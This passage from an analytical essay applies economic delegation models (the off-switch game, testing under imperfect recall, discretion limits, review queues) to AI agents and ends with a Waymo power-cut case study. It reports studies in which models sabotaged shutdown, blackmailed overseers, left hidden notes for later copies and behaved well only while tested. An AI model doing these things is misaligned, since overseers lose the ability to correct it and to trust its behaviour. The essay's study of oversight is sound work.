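This also leaves head office with fewer ways to correct an agent, since it can't cut the agent's pay or withhold a promotion. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may work poorly on AI agents because people struggle to interpret the agents' decisions and the agents operate at such speed and scale.

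Economists call hidden effort a problem of moral hazard and hidden characteristics a problem of adverse selection. With AI agents, adverse selection is probably the more serious of the two, because head office may know exactly how hard an agent is working without knowing what goal it is pursuing. Rauba and colleagues note that supervisors can't easily interpret the parameters that determine an agent's behaviour, and often can't see the reasoning behind its decisions.

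### Goals set by training and by the supplier

An employee joins a firm with her own interests, which may conflict with the firm's. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argue in *The Off-Switch Game* that an artificial agent has no inherent conflict with its user, and that conflict arises only from gaps in how designers specify its goals. For example, an ordering agent trained to avoid empty shelves might serve a retail chain well until a shortage, when filling the shelves in one shop empties them in another.

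The resulting aims may not be stable. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which language models chose as consistently as the rational decision-makers in economics textbooks, but they also cite work that disputes whether the models' preferences are stable or easy to steer. In another experiment they cite, training a model to write computer code with security flaws also changed its behaviour on unrelated subjects. It gave dangerous advice, including a suggestion that a user with marital problems hire an assassin.

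Most companies buy a model from a supplier that has already trained it. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) tested how far the buyer can change the model's recommendations. The study covered 20 business decisions, each with two options. In one decision, contamination in a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the factory can either keep producing while it monitors the levels or halt production until it finds the source. Halting fits the values that suppliers typically train into their models, such as safety and honesty, while keeping production running puts more weight on cost and continuity.

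Park asked each model for its choice 50 times under neutral wording, then asked again with one of three pressures towards the cheaper option: duties to shareholders, a financial crisis or competition. He counted a reversal when a model that had favoured the supplier's values under neutral wording chose the other option more than half the time under pressure.

| Model in Park's experiment | Decisions where it favoured the supplier's values under neutral wording | Reversals under pressure |
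|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before value training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (66.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B after value training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (8.8%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25.0%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (1.7%) |

The two versions of Llama share the same design, so the difference between them comes from the later training, which taught the model to follow instructions and respect certain values. The commercial models differed most on decisions affecting third parties, where pressure reversed GPT's choice in 78% of cases and Claude's in 11%. Neither reversed any choice about physical safety or honesty. A buyer's choice of supplier therefore also determines which recommendations the buyer can change through pressure.

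Park expresses the strength of a default as the statistical distance from the model's usual choice probabilities to an even split between the options. The distance is 0.51 if the model normally chooses one option 90% of the time, 1.61 at 99% and 2.76 at 99.9%. For the trained Llama, pressure reversed two of the four decisions with the weakest defaults and none of the nine with the strongest.

These results probably overstate how much useful flexibility the training removed. In the ten decisions where untrained Llama favoured the supplier's values, it did so only 58% of the time on average, so a slight push could reverse its preference, and some of its flexibility was indecision. The added wording also put pressure on the model without giving it new evidence about matters such as the contamination, and many firms would want a model to resist such pressure. Park kept the prompts simple on purpose,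 so the experiment doesn't show how the models would respond to detailed instructions and good reasons.

In a second experiment, the two versions of Llama ranked five groups by priority in eight business decisions, such as cutting costs. Before value training, the model put shareholders first in 69% of its answers and customers first in 8%. Afterwards, it put shareholders first in 28% and customers first in 42%. The weights it gave the five groups were about as far from equal as before, so the training had replaced one set of priorities with another. An ordering agent that puts customers first might overstock to keep shelves full, though Park did not test ordering.

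Suppliers also update their models, and an update could change the agent's bias in every shop at once, even when demand is steady. Park recommends repeating such tests after each update, which would mean testing agents more often than most firms would test an established manager.

### When the bias grows with the shock

The shop manager's bias of 2 crates is constant. If a delegate's bias instead depends on the local shock θ, volatility can affect the choice between delegation and central control differently.

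Suppose an agent orders one and a half times the adjustment the shop needs. Its bias is 0.5θ, and its average loss is 0.25σ², a quarter of what the chain loses by keeping the standing order. Both losses grow in proportion to the variance, so delegation is better at any level of volatility. If the bias were larger than the shock, central control would always be better.

Now suppose the bias is 0.2θ². The agent orders only 0.2 crates too many for a shock of 1 crate, but 20 too many for a shock of 10. If the shop needs 10 fewer crates than usual, the agent orders 10 more than usual. The average of θ⁴ is L⁴/5, so the average loss is 0.04 × L⁴/5, or 0.008L⁴.

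| Daily loss | Quiet week (L = 3) | Volatile week (L = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Head office keeps the standing order | 3.00 | 33.33 |
| Delegate with a constant bias of 2 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Delegate with a bias of 0.5θ | 0.75 | 8.33 |
| Delegate with a bias of 0.2θ² | 0.65 | 80.00 |

The delegate in the bottom row is the best choice in the quiet week and by far the worst in the volatile one. Head office should take the decision back once L exceeds about 6.5. Volatility therefore now favours central control, even though the agent sees every shock perfectly, the shops don't need to coordinate and head office knows nothing about the day's conditions.

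The best cap on orders also depends on the bias. It rises as shocks get larger if the bias is constant, but with a bias of 0.2θ² it falls from about 2.4 crates above the standing order in the quiet week to about 1.5 in the volatile one. In that volatile week, the best cap reduces the loss only slightly, from 33.3 without delegation to 31.6.

An AI agent's bias may grow in this way because designers can specify and test what the agent should do in ordinary conditions, and the situations they failed to foresee are more likely to be extreme. But no study cited here has measured how an AI agent's bias varies with the size of a shock, and 0.2θ² is only an example. People may have the same problem. In the recession study's model, managers' bias also gets worse in a crisis, because they resist closures and layoffs that they would never face in a normal year.

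Head office may misjudge the bias as well. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment that examined two reasons: people expect an AI system to choose as humans would, and in particular as they would themselves. The paper's model shows how such mistakes distort delegation when people use AI to avoid the effort of studying a decision. For example, a buyer might lose 5 a day by making the decision herself, counting the value of her time. If she believes the agent's bias is 2, she expects to lose only 4 by delegating. If the bias is actually 3, delegating loses her 9.

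### The off-switch game

A biased agent does less harm if it asks before acting and accepts the answer. AI safety researchers have long worried that a capable agent would not do this, because it cannot achieve any goal once it is switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that an agent may have good reason to let a person stop it if it is trying to serve that person and is unsure what she wants.

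In the off-switch game, an agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to approve or stop it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models the action's value as a random draw that the human sees but the agent doesn't, so the human's answer gives the agent information about that value.

Suppose the agent is considering an unusually large order, which is worth +10 to the chain with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. If the agent places it without asking, the order is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If it asks a manager who is always right, she approves the good orders and stops the bad ones, so the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she gives the wrong answer with probability *p*, the average is 6 − 10*p*.

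| Chance the order is good | Act at once | Ask a human who is never wrong | Ask a human who is wrong one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 80% | 6.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| 95% | 9.0 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

The agent never does worse by asking a human who makes no mistakes, however confident it is. If the human can be wrong, and gains and losses are equal, the agent should ask whenever the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. An agent that is 60% confident should ask unless the human is wrong more than 40% of the time. At 95% confidence, that threshold falls to 5%.

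Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a formula for an agent whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve. Its gain from deferring, compared with its best alternative, is

Δ = v × g − |μ| × C,

where *v* is the variance of its belief, *g* is how sharply the human's chance of approving rises with the action's value, μ is the value the agent expects, and *C* is the chance that the human overrules its best guess. The last term is the cost of being stopped at random, say by a power cut. Deferring is worthwhile only if the human's judgement adds more than that. The paper's example of someone who shouldn't have an off switch is a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car.

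#### Confidence, cost and bias

This result means volatility can be useful, because an agent that recognises unfamiliar conditions becomes less certain and asks more often. As with selective delegation, this fails if the agent doesn't recognise that conditions have changed. Suppose a change in the neighbourhood has reduced the chance that an order is good to 60%, but the agent still believes it is 95%. With a manager who is wrong one time in ten, the agent will act without asking and earn the chain 2 on average, when asking would have earned 5.

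Designers can't fix this by making the agent as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an agent produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Uncertainty beyond that made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. An agent that handles pricing, ordering and supplier contracts may therefore be harder to keep deferential than one that orders milk.

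The game also leaves out the time the human spends answering. If the agent is 95% confident and the manager is wrong 2% of the time, asking adds only 0.3 to the average value of the order. If her time is worth more than that, the agent should act without asking.

Whether an agent defers also depends on how closely its goals match the human's. Suppose training has left the agent valuing every completed order by *d* more than its manager does. If the manager is never wrong, the agent still prefers to ask unless *d* is above 10, because a bad order loses 10. Human error lowers that threshold. If the manager is wrong 2% of the time and the agent is 95% confident in the order, it prefers to act without asking once *d* exceeds about 4.4.

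### When each side knows something the other does not

The original off-switch game gives the human all the information, but an AI agent often knows things that its user doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that in such cases even an agent with exactly the right goals, working for a perfectly rational human, should sometimes act without asking.

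In one example, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1 or version 2 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI agent has code that works on only one version, and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely.

| Value of running the code | Code for version 1 | Code for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1 | +3 | −5 (it crashes) |
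| Computer runs version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the user has to answer without knowing what kind of code it has. If her computer runs version 1, she should refuse, since the average of +3 and −5 is negative. If it runs version 2, she should approve, since the average of −1 and +5 is positive. The average value of always asking is therefore (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The agent does better if it runs version 1 code without asking, since the worst result is a loss of 1, and asks only about version 2 code, which could crash the computer. If the user answers as before, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

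In this example the agent makes the low-risk decisions itself and refers the dangerous ones to the user. When it asks, she can infer that it has version 2 code.

The agent could remedy this by telling the user which code it has. The user would then approve only when code and computer match, and the average value would be (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if either side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make every decision. In a grocery chain, the agent would have to show the manager all its data, or the manager would have to tell the agent everything about the street, neither of which is easy in a busy week.

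Partial remedies can backfire. Garber and colleagues show that giving the human more information, giving the agent less, or letting the two exchange a limited number of messages can make it best for the agent to defer less often. Their results assume that the human and the agent have identical goals, so acting alone is the right choice in these cases. But a biased agent might also act alone, and head office could not tell the two kinds of agent apart from outside.

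### The case for some disobedience

Head office could avoid the problem by requiring the agent to follow every instruction, but *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) describes a drawback. People make mistakes in their instructions, and a robot that has learned their preferences from many earlier orders may serve them better by ignoring an occasional one.

Suppose a manager tells the agent each morning how many extra crates to order. Her figure is right on average, with a variance of 9. If the agent obeys, the chain loses 9 a day. If the right number is the same every day and the agent orders the average of her last nine figures, the errors largely cancel and the chain loses only 1 a day.

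Then a street festival comes, and the shop needs 10 more crates than usual. The manager knows this and tells the agent to order more. An agent that cannot represent festivals will treat the high figure as another mistake and keep ordering the average, for a loss of about 101 that day, compared with 9 for an obedient agent. If more than 8% of days are like this, obedience is better overall.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* reaches a similar conclusion about agents with a faulty model of what people want. A robot whose model includes irrelevant features can still do better than one that obeys blindly, but a robot whose model leaves out relevant features may do worse. The paper therefore recommends giving robots more complex models rather than simpler ones, and making any approximations err towards obedience. Volatility strengthens that advice, because a regime change often introduces something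 the model leaves out.

### Agents that go beyond their authority

Obedience is harder to define when the instructions are broad. Kolt considers a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which websites the agent may use, whether it must check with the user along the way or whether it may hire other agents. A human employee would fill many of these gaps from custom and common sense. An agent may fill them differently and exceed its authority without disobeying an instruction.

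Some AI models have also acted against the people overseeing them. Hadfield and Koh cite tests from 2025 in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its shutdown mechanism and Anthropic's Claude tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. Rauba and colleagues describe a related study in which Lynch and colleagues (2025) put models from several developers in simulated workplaces. Models misbehaved when they faced replacement or when their goal conflicted with the company's. The misbehaviour was avoidable only when neither condition was present.

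These situations were staged, so they show that such behaviour is possible but give little evidence of how often it happens in ordinary work. The models involved have also since been replaced by newer ones. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the cooperative agent of the off-switch game, which treats an attempt to stop it as evidence that it was about to make a mistake. Delegation in volatile conditions often depends on being able to take a decision back from the agent, which resembles the threats under which these models misbehaved.

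### Why a good record may not last

Firms usually give people more authority after seeing how they handle a limited role. But an AI agent's good results in a limited role may be weak evidence of how it will behave in a larger one.

This can happen without any deception. A head office that judged by results in quiet weeks would promote the agent with a bias of 0.2θ² over the manager with a constant bias of 2, and would discover its mistake only in a volatile week.

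Deception makes records even less informative. Suppose head office thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent is misaligned. If a misaligned agent would reveal itself in 2% of orders, 100 good orders reduce that chance to about 1.5%. But if it would behave perfectly until it had more authority, 100 or even 10,000 good orders would leave the chance at 10%.

### Tests that hide what is real

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, ask whether testing can still work on such an agent. In their model, a principal can run simulated tasks before deciding whether to deploy an AI, but can't restrict its options or punish it. An aligned AI always wants to choose the good action, and a misaligned AI wants to choose the bad one. If the AI knows when it is being tested, a misaligned AI passes every test and misbehaves afterwards, so testing is worthless.

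The principal can do better if the AI can't tell tests from real use. She might reset its memory after each task, or run many identical copies. If she deploys only an AI with a perfect score, a misaligned AI that always misbehaves won't be deployed, and one that never misbehaves will be deployed but gain nothing from it. A misaligned AI therefore does best by misbehaving at random, which gives her a chance to catch it.

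Suppose a misaligned AI gains *R* from the bad action in real use, loses 1 from the good one and gets nothing if she doesn't deploy it. With *N* tests, it will choose the good action with probability

N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1).

With enough tests, the principal catches almost every misaligned AI. When R is 1, a misaligned AI passes a single test 25% of the time and nine tests less than 0.1% of the time. When R is 9, the AI has more to gain from deployment, so it behaves better to get deployed. It passes nine tests 15% of the time and thirty tests 1.6% of the time.

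She may also benefit from deploying a misaligned AI. Suppose a good action is worth 1 to her, a bad one is worth -1, and R is 9. If she sets the pass mark just below 90% good actions, a misaligned AI will behave well about 90% of the time, both in tests and in real use, and her average payoff will be roughly 0.8. She gets this benefit only if she can commit to the pass mark in advance, though she can screen out misaligned AI even without that commitment.

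An AI that remembers its past tasks is harder to test. The principal can keep it unsure which tasks are tests by choosing the number of tests at random, but she must commit to that too. Otherwise the AI knows that the last possible task has to be real, and by backward induction she learns nothing from testing. An ordering agent that keeps a log of previous orders is closer to this case. Wiping its memory may not be enough either. Hadfield and Koh cite a safety test in which Claude expected to lose its memory and tried to leave hidden notes for later copies of itself.

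#### Clues that a task is real

Chen and colleagues show that screening still works when the AI has some clues about whether it is being tested, provided that anything it might see in real use can also appear in tests. Such clues, and presumably notes from earlier copies, may help a misaligned AI avoid detection for longer, but enough tests will still expose it.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) shows what happens when an AI can sometimes tell tests from real use. If some clues appear only in real use, a misaligned AI can behave well until it sees one, and no number of tests will catch it. If many tests contain clues but real use doesn't, the AI's best opportunity to misbehave is when it sees none. Some tests will also lack clues, so more testing can catch it.

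Volatility could help a misaligned AI tell real use from a test. A real heatwave shows up in weather reports, news, supplier messages and the sales of a thousand products, which would be hard to simulate together. Wider limits could also give the test away. If a chain lets an agent change orders by 40 crates only after it has proved itself with a limit of 10, the agent can infer from the higher limit that the trial is over. To avoid giving these clues, tests would have to include rare events and wide limits.

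#### Limiting the damage instead

*Friend or Foe* (2025) assumes it may be impossible to find out whether an AI is aligned. A designer asks the AI for a probability forecast, then applies the decision rule that would be best if the forecast were true. An aligned AI reports truthfully, while a misaligned AI aims to harm the designer but will be detected if its forecast falls outside what she considers possible. The designer therefore tries to structure the AI's information and discretion so that the worst outcome is tolerable.

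The grocery chain can do something similar with a discretion limit. Suppose that in the volatile week an aligned agent orders exactly the right amount when the limit allows it, while a hostile one always chooses the worst order allowed. If the agent may change the order by up to 10 crates either way, the average loss is zero with an aligned agent and 233 with a hostile one. With a limit of 4 crates, the average loss is 7.2 with the aligned agent and 89.3 with the hostile one.

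If head office puts the chance of a hostile agent at 10%, delegating with the wide limit loses 23.3 a day on average, compared with 33.3 under the standing order. This fits Herrmann and colleagues' conclusion that an agent need not be perfectly aligned to be worth trusting with one kind of decision. The tighter limit reduces the average loss to 15.4 a day. It does better than the wide limit when the chance of a hostile agent is above about 5%, and better than the standing order until that chance reaches about 32%.

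## How delegation affects human overseers

A discretion limit often works by passing larger orders to a person, so it helps only if that person can tell good orders from bad ones. In the off-switch game, a doubtful order was worth 2 on average if the agent acted without asking and 6 if it asked a manager who was never wrong. If she examines one request in ten and approves the rest unread, the average drops to 2.4. The overseer's knowledge and time therefore limit the value of the right to overrule an AI agent, and delegation affects both.

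### Authority as a reason to investigate

People work harder to find the best option when their findings are likely to affect the decision. Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority depends on this. In the model, the subordinate's favourite project is worth 1 to her, and the principal's favourite is worth less. If the principal has formal authority and becomes informed with probability *E*, the subordinate's findings matter only when the principal has learned nothing. Becoming informed is therefore worth 1 − *E* to the subordinate.

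If the subordinate has formal authority, becoming informed always gets her the project she likes best. Otherwise she has to rely on the principal's suggestion, which is worth βE to her on average, so becoming informed is worth 1 − βE. With E = 0.5 and β = 0.2, that is 0.9, compared with 0.5 when the principal has authority. Delegation makes her work harder, but the principal loses control over the choice of project. When both are informed, the subordinate's favourite is now chosen, and it gives the principal only a fraction α of what the principal's own favourite would.

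An AI agent needs no such encouragement, but if it takes over a decision from a person, that person has less reason to investigate.

### Keeping a person attentive

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model to a principal who gives the final decision to either a human or an AI. The human, knowing how capable the AI is, then chooses how much effort to put into investigating. The party without the final decision reports what it has learned, with evidence, and the other party decides. If neither has learned anything, nothing happens.

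The AI learns the value of every option with probability *E*, at no cost, and recommends the one the principal likes best. Let e₁ be the chance that the human becomes informed when she has authority, and e₀ the chance when the AI has it. The principal should give the AI authority if E is at least α. Otherwise, she should do so only if

(1 − E)/(1 − E/α) ≥ e₁/e₀.

The left side grows as the human's aims diverge from the principal's, and the right side measures how much harder the human works when she has authority.

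Suppose a manager at the grocery chain, working without AI, finds the order she prefers on 80% of days, and the burden of searching rises with the square of her chance of success. Her preferred order gives the chain 90% of the best possible result, while head office's preferred order gives her 20% of the benefit she would get from her own.

| Days on which the AI finds the best order | Days on which the manager is informed, if the AI decides | Days on which she is informed, if she decides | Chain's result if the AI decides | Chain's result if she decides |
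|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no AI) | 80% | 80% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 20% | 64% | 77% | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 40% | 72% | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| 80% | 16% | 67% | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 8% | 66% | 0.91 | 0.90 |

When the AI has authority, the manager soon stops looking, or is tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel", as Athey and colleagues put it. An AI that succeeds on half of all days then leaves the chain worse off than having no AI, because it doesn't make up for the effort she stops making. The same AI helps if she keeps the authority to decide. In this example, the chain should give the AI authority only if it succeeds on more than about 89% of days.

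#### Weaker and more annoying software

A principal should therefore sometimes use a less reliable AI than the best available. If head office had already committed to letting the AI decide, raising the AI's success rate from zero to 50% would reduce the chain's result from 0.72 to 0.68, so head office would be wrong to pay for the improvement. This no longer holds once the AI is good enough, and a perfect AI should always decide.

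A biased AI can also keep a person alert. Suppose head office's preferred order now gives the manager 60% of what her own would, and the AI finds it on half of all days. She has the final say, but because she can comfortably fall back on the AI's suggestion, she is informed on only 56% of days and the chain gets 0.72. If the AI instead recommended orders worth almost nothing to her and 0.8 to the chain, she would be informed on 80% of days to avoid having to use them, and the chain would get 0.80. Athey and colleagues call such an AI "antagonistic".

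Few firms would try this on purpose, and it might fail for reasons the model leaves out. In the model, the manager stays in the job whatever happens, but a real manager could leave or stop reading the recommendations.

#### An AI that gets worse without warning

The table assumes that the manager knows how good the AI is. Suppose the AI has been finding the best order on 90% of days, so head office has given it the decision. A change in conditions then cuts its success rate to 50%, and nobody has noticed yet. The manager is still informed on only 8% of days, and the chain's result falls from 0.91 to 0.54. If she had kept the decision, she would still be informed on 66% of days and the result would be 0.76. Giving the AI authority raised the chain's daily result by less than 0.01 before the change and lowers it by more than 0.2 afterwards.

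Even this may be optimistic. The AI in the example either finds the best order or recommends nothing, so its failures are obvious. Most overseers have a harder job because their agent always proposes something, and they have to work out whether it is wrong.

### How carefully people check

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task herself, hand it to an AI without checking, or hand it over and check the result. More effort spent checking catches more errors, with diminishing returns, and she redoes the task if she finds one. She weighs her benefit from success against her loss from failure and the effort involved. Her employer has more at stake in the outcome, bears only part of the burden of her effort, and judges her by results without seeing how she got them.

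The worker's payoff rises or falls linearly with how often she delegates, so she does best by delegating either everything or nothing. A tiny change in the AI's accuracy can therefore switch her from doing all the work herself to delegating all of it without checking.

The table below applies the paper's default values to a worker who gets the task right 75% of the time at an effort cost of 1. She gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure. The employer gains 14 from success and loses 12 from failure, and also counts 30% of her effort cost.

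| Worker | AI is right 65% of the time | AI is right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot spot the AI's errors | Does the task herself; worth 7.2 to the employer | Delegates without checking; worth 6.2 |
| Good at spotting them | Delegates and catches 61% of errors; worth 8.8 | Delegates and catches 58% of errors; worth 9.3 |

For the worker in the top row, the better AI lowers the success rate from 75% to 70%. She judges the AI's quality correctly, but delegates because doing so saves her effort worth 1, while she loses only 0.7 from the five extra failures in every hundred tasks. Her employer loses 1.3 from those failures. A more accurate tool therefore doesn't improve every worker's results, and the employer's largest losses could come from the people it relied on to catch errors.

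Getting better at checking can also make a worker less valuable to her employer. With the less accurate AI, the first worker starts delegating once she can catch about 35% of its errors. Delegating then benefits her, but it lowers the success rate from 75% to 74% and her value to the employer from 7.2 to 7.0. Further improvement in her checking more than makes up for this loss.

#### Less time and outdated beliefs

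A volatile week makes both problems worse. Huang and colleagues consider a worker who may not have enough time to do the task herself or to check the AI properly. With the more accurate AI, the good checker in the table would choose to spend about 0.7 on checking each task. If she has only 0.2, she catches 29% of errors instead of 58%.

They also find that a worker who overestimates the AI delegates more work without checking it. If the AI's accuracy fell from 70% to 50% and the worker who cannot spot errors still believed it was 70%, she would keep delegating everything. Her value to the employer would fall to 1.0, compared with 7.2 if she did the work herself.

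Employers can make careful delegation more common by rewarding the effort workers put into checking, provided they can observe that effort. A larger reward for successful outcomes is less dependable because its effect varies with the worker's ability.

#### What approval figures hide

Measuring how much people really check an AI's work is difficult. Huang and colleagues illustrate a possible method with records of one clinician who read 38 patients' chest X-rays, once alone and once with an AI's predictions. A reading counted as correct only if it matched experts' conclusions on all 14 conditions. The clinician was correct in 17 cases alone and 15 with the AI's help, while the AI alone was correct in 14. Huang and colleagues infer from these results that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors.

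The 9% is based on a single extra correct case, and it assumes that the clinician never replaced a right answer from the AI with a wrong one. Huang and colleagues offer it as a demonstration of the method, so it is weak evidence about clinicians in general. But it shows why time spent is a poor measure of oversight. By their calculation, the clinician spent about 62% as long checking the AI's answers as reading the images without it, so a supervisor who saw only the hours would have thought the checking was thorough.

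Approval rates, such as the more than 95% Afresh gave for its ordering software, are no better a measure of how well reviewers stop mistakes. A chain could learn more by slipping known mistakes into the requests and counting how many its reviewers stop.

Other research that Huang and colleagues cite suggests that people tend to rely more on an AI's advice when tasks are harder and less predictable, even where the AI is less accurate, and that they check less under time pressure. If that holds for shop managers, they will tend to approve the most orders without proper review in the weeks when the agent is most likely to be wrong.

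### Review queues

Even careful reviewers can be overwhelmed if too many requests reach them. Suppose that head office's reviewers clear 60 requests an hour from a single queue. If *r* requests an hour arrive at random, and the time each review takes also varies at random, the average time from request to answer is

60/(60 − r) minutes.

An answer takes 4 minutes at 45 requests an hour and 20 minutes at 57, so with about a quarter more requests, answers take five times as long. Above 60 requests an hour, the queue grows until the surge ends.

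A backlog of requests can outlast the surge that caused it. If reviewers can handle 60 requests an hour and 90 an hour arrive for two hours, 60 are left waiting at the end, and a new request takes about an hour to reach the front. When arrivals return to 45 an hour, the reviewers have spare capacity for only 15 more, so clearing the backlog takes another four hours.

Whether a shock hits one shop or all of them matters more than its size at any one shop. Suppose the 45 requests an hour come from 100 shops, each with its own agent. If a street festival makes one agent ask ten times as often, the total rises to about 49 an hour and the average answer takes five and a half minutes. But if a heatwave makes every agent ask only one and a half times as often, the total rises to 67.5 and the reviewers fall steadily behind. An escalation rule that has worked through years of local shocks can therefore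 fail the first time a shock hits every shop at once.

Agents that ask for help when conditions are unfamiliar don't avoid this problem. A shared shock makes conditions unfamiliar for all of them at once, and the better they are at noticing the change, the more requests overseers receive at the same time.

#### Waiting, rushing and choosing

Reviewers who fall behind can clear the queue by spending half as long on each request, which lets them handle 120 an hour, but they will catch fewer mistakes. The overload is then harder to see because the delays are gone and a person still approves every order.

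Waiting for approval can also cause losses, because an order that misses the supplier's deadline usually defaults to the standing order. In the earlier example of a volatile week with a poor estimate, the standing order lost 33.3 a day, while an agent that allowed properly for its error lost 22.2. An agent that asked for approval and got no answer in time would therefore do worse than one that went ahead without asking.

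Head office can do better by declining to review some requests. In the off-switch example, a manager who is wrong one time in ten adds 3 to the average value of an order that has a 60% chance of being good, but only 1 if the chance is 80%. Suppose 45 requests of each type arrive every hour, and reviewers can examine 60 an hour. If they take requests as they come, they gain about 120 an hour. If they examine only the 45 more doubtful ones and let the agents decide the rest, they gain 135 an hour and answer in 4 minutes on average.

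Like selective delegation, this works only if the agents can identify their more doubtful orders. When many agents send the same question, it is better to answer it once for all of them. A hundred requests about bottled water in a heatwave may need only one decision about how to share out the warehouse's stock.

### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, faced this problem on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electricity substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's arrangement resembles that of a language model placing orders, in that the vehicle makes the driving decisions and sometimes requests help from a person.

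Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's remote staff answer requests from a vehicle's software, which can accept or reject their advice. They do not drive the vehicles or watch them continuously. In February 2026, about 70 staff were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43 vehicles. That is enough only if few vehicles need help at the same time.

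#### What the vehicles asked

*Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) was Waymo's first account of the power cut, published within days. The company's vehicles treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they may request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to cross. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday. The power cut also caused a "concentrated spike" in requests, creating a backlog that delayed answers and added to the congestion.

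Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in January, when it answered questions from California's Public Utilities Commission. The first traffic lights failed at about noon, and for several hours the vehicles had no notable difficulty. At around 5 pm, their requests for confirmation rose well above the usual level. A vehicle waits until somebody answers its request, so some stood still at junctions. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended the service and began parking its vehicles or calling them back.

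Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles were in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96% of the stops ended with the vehicle driving on by itself. The count includes vehicles stuck behind other traffic as well as those stopped at dark traffic lights, so it overstates how many were waiting for remote staff. Waymo did not tell the commission how many requests its staff received or how long they took to answer, so nobody outside the company can work out how far demand exceeded capacity.

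#### What was delayed

The overload also affected people trying to tell Waymo about the problem. The city's emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, according to The Voice of San Francisco, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of the city's March hearing, *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, Waymo also blamed the surge in remote assistance requests for slow answers on the hotline.

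At least three vehicles directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut. KQED reported that Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 vehicles and that first responders moved two.

No single vehicle had to make a bad decision for this to happen. Asking before crossing a dark junction is sensible when an answer comes in seconds. Waymo wrote that it had introduced the checks as a precaution early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. But the fleet had since grown, and this power cut was larger and lasted into the evening.

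What a vehicle does by default while it waits for human help also matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that a driving system's classification should depend on this behavior. He would classify a system as level 4, the industry's term for driving that needs no human fallback within set conditions, if it keeps moving safely or reaches a sufficiently safe state while it waits. A stationary vehicle may be safe for its passenger but still delay an ambulance.

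#### What Waymo changed

Waymo told the commission that it had added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights, so that it can respond sooner. In December, it suspended service nearly an hour after the surge in requests. Part of the delay was deliberate. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's Sam Cooper said at the hearing that the company did not pause service immediately because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations.

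The company can also now mark a region as having a blackout. Its product manager Chinmay Jain told the hearing that vehicles in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). One decision at headquarters thus replaces many separate confirmations, which leaves remote staff free for questions that concern only one vehicle. This suits a problem that affects many vehicles at once and that headquarters can see for itself.

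Letting vehicles cross without asking remote staff removes a check. Whether that is safe depends on how often staff would have told a vehicle not to cross, a figure that Waymo's accounts of the power cut do not include. If staff nearly always agreed with the vehicle, the check added little except delay.

Remote staff also sometimes give wrong answers. Every large operator told US Senator Ed Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff, but his office notes that a federal investigation into an incident involving a Waymo vehicle casts doubt on this. Hurrying remote staff through a backlog could therefore put safety at risk as well as traffic flow.

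Waymo said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but at the hearing it would not say how many people it had added. Jain said the company could add remote staff as demand required. City supervisors were unconvinced, and Missy Cummings of George Mason University told Insurance Journal (*Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025) that the episode showed that operators' use of remote assistance needed regulation. A state law already required operators to connect first responders with a person within 30 seconds, starting in July 2026, but it set no limit on how long remote staff could take to respond to a waiting vehicle.

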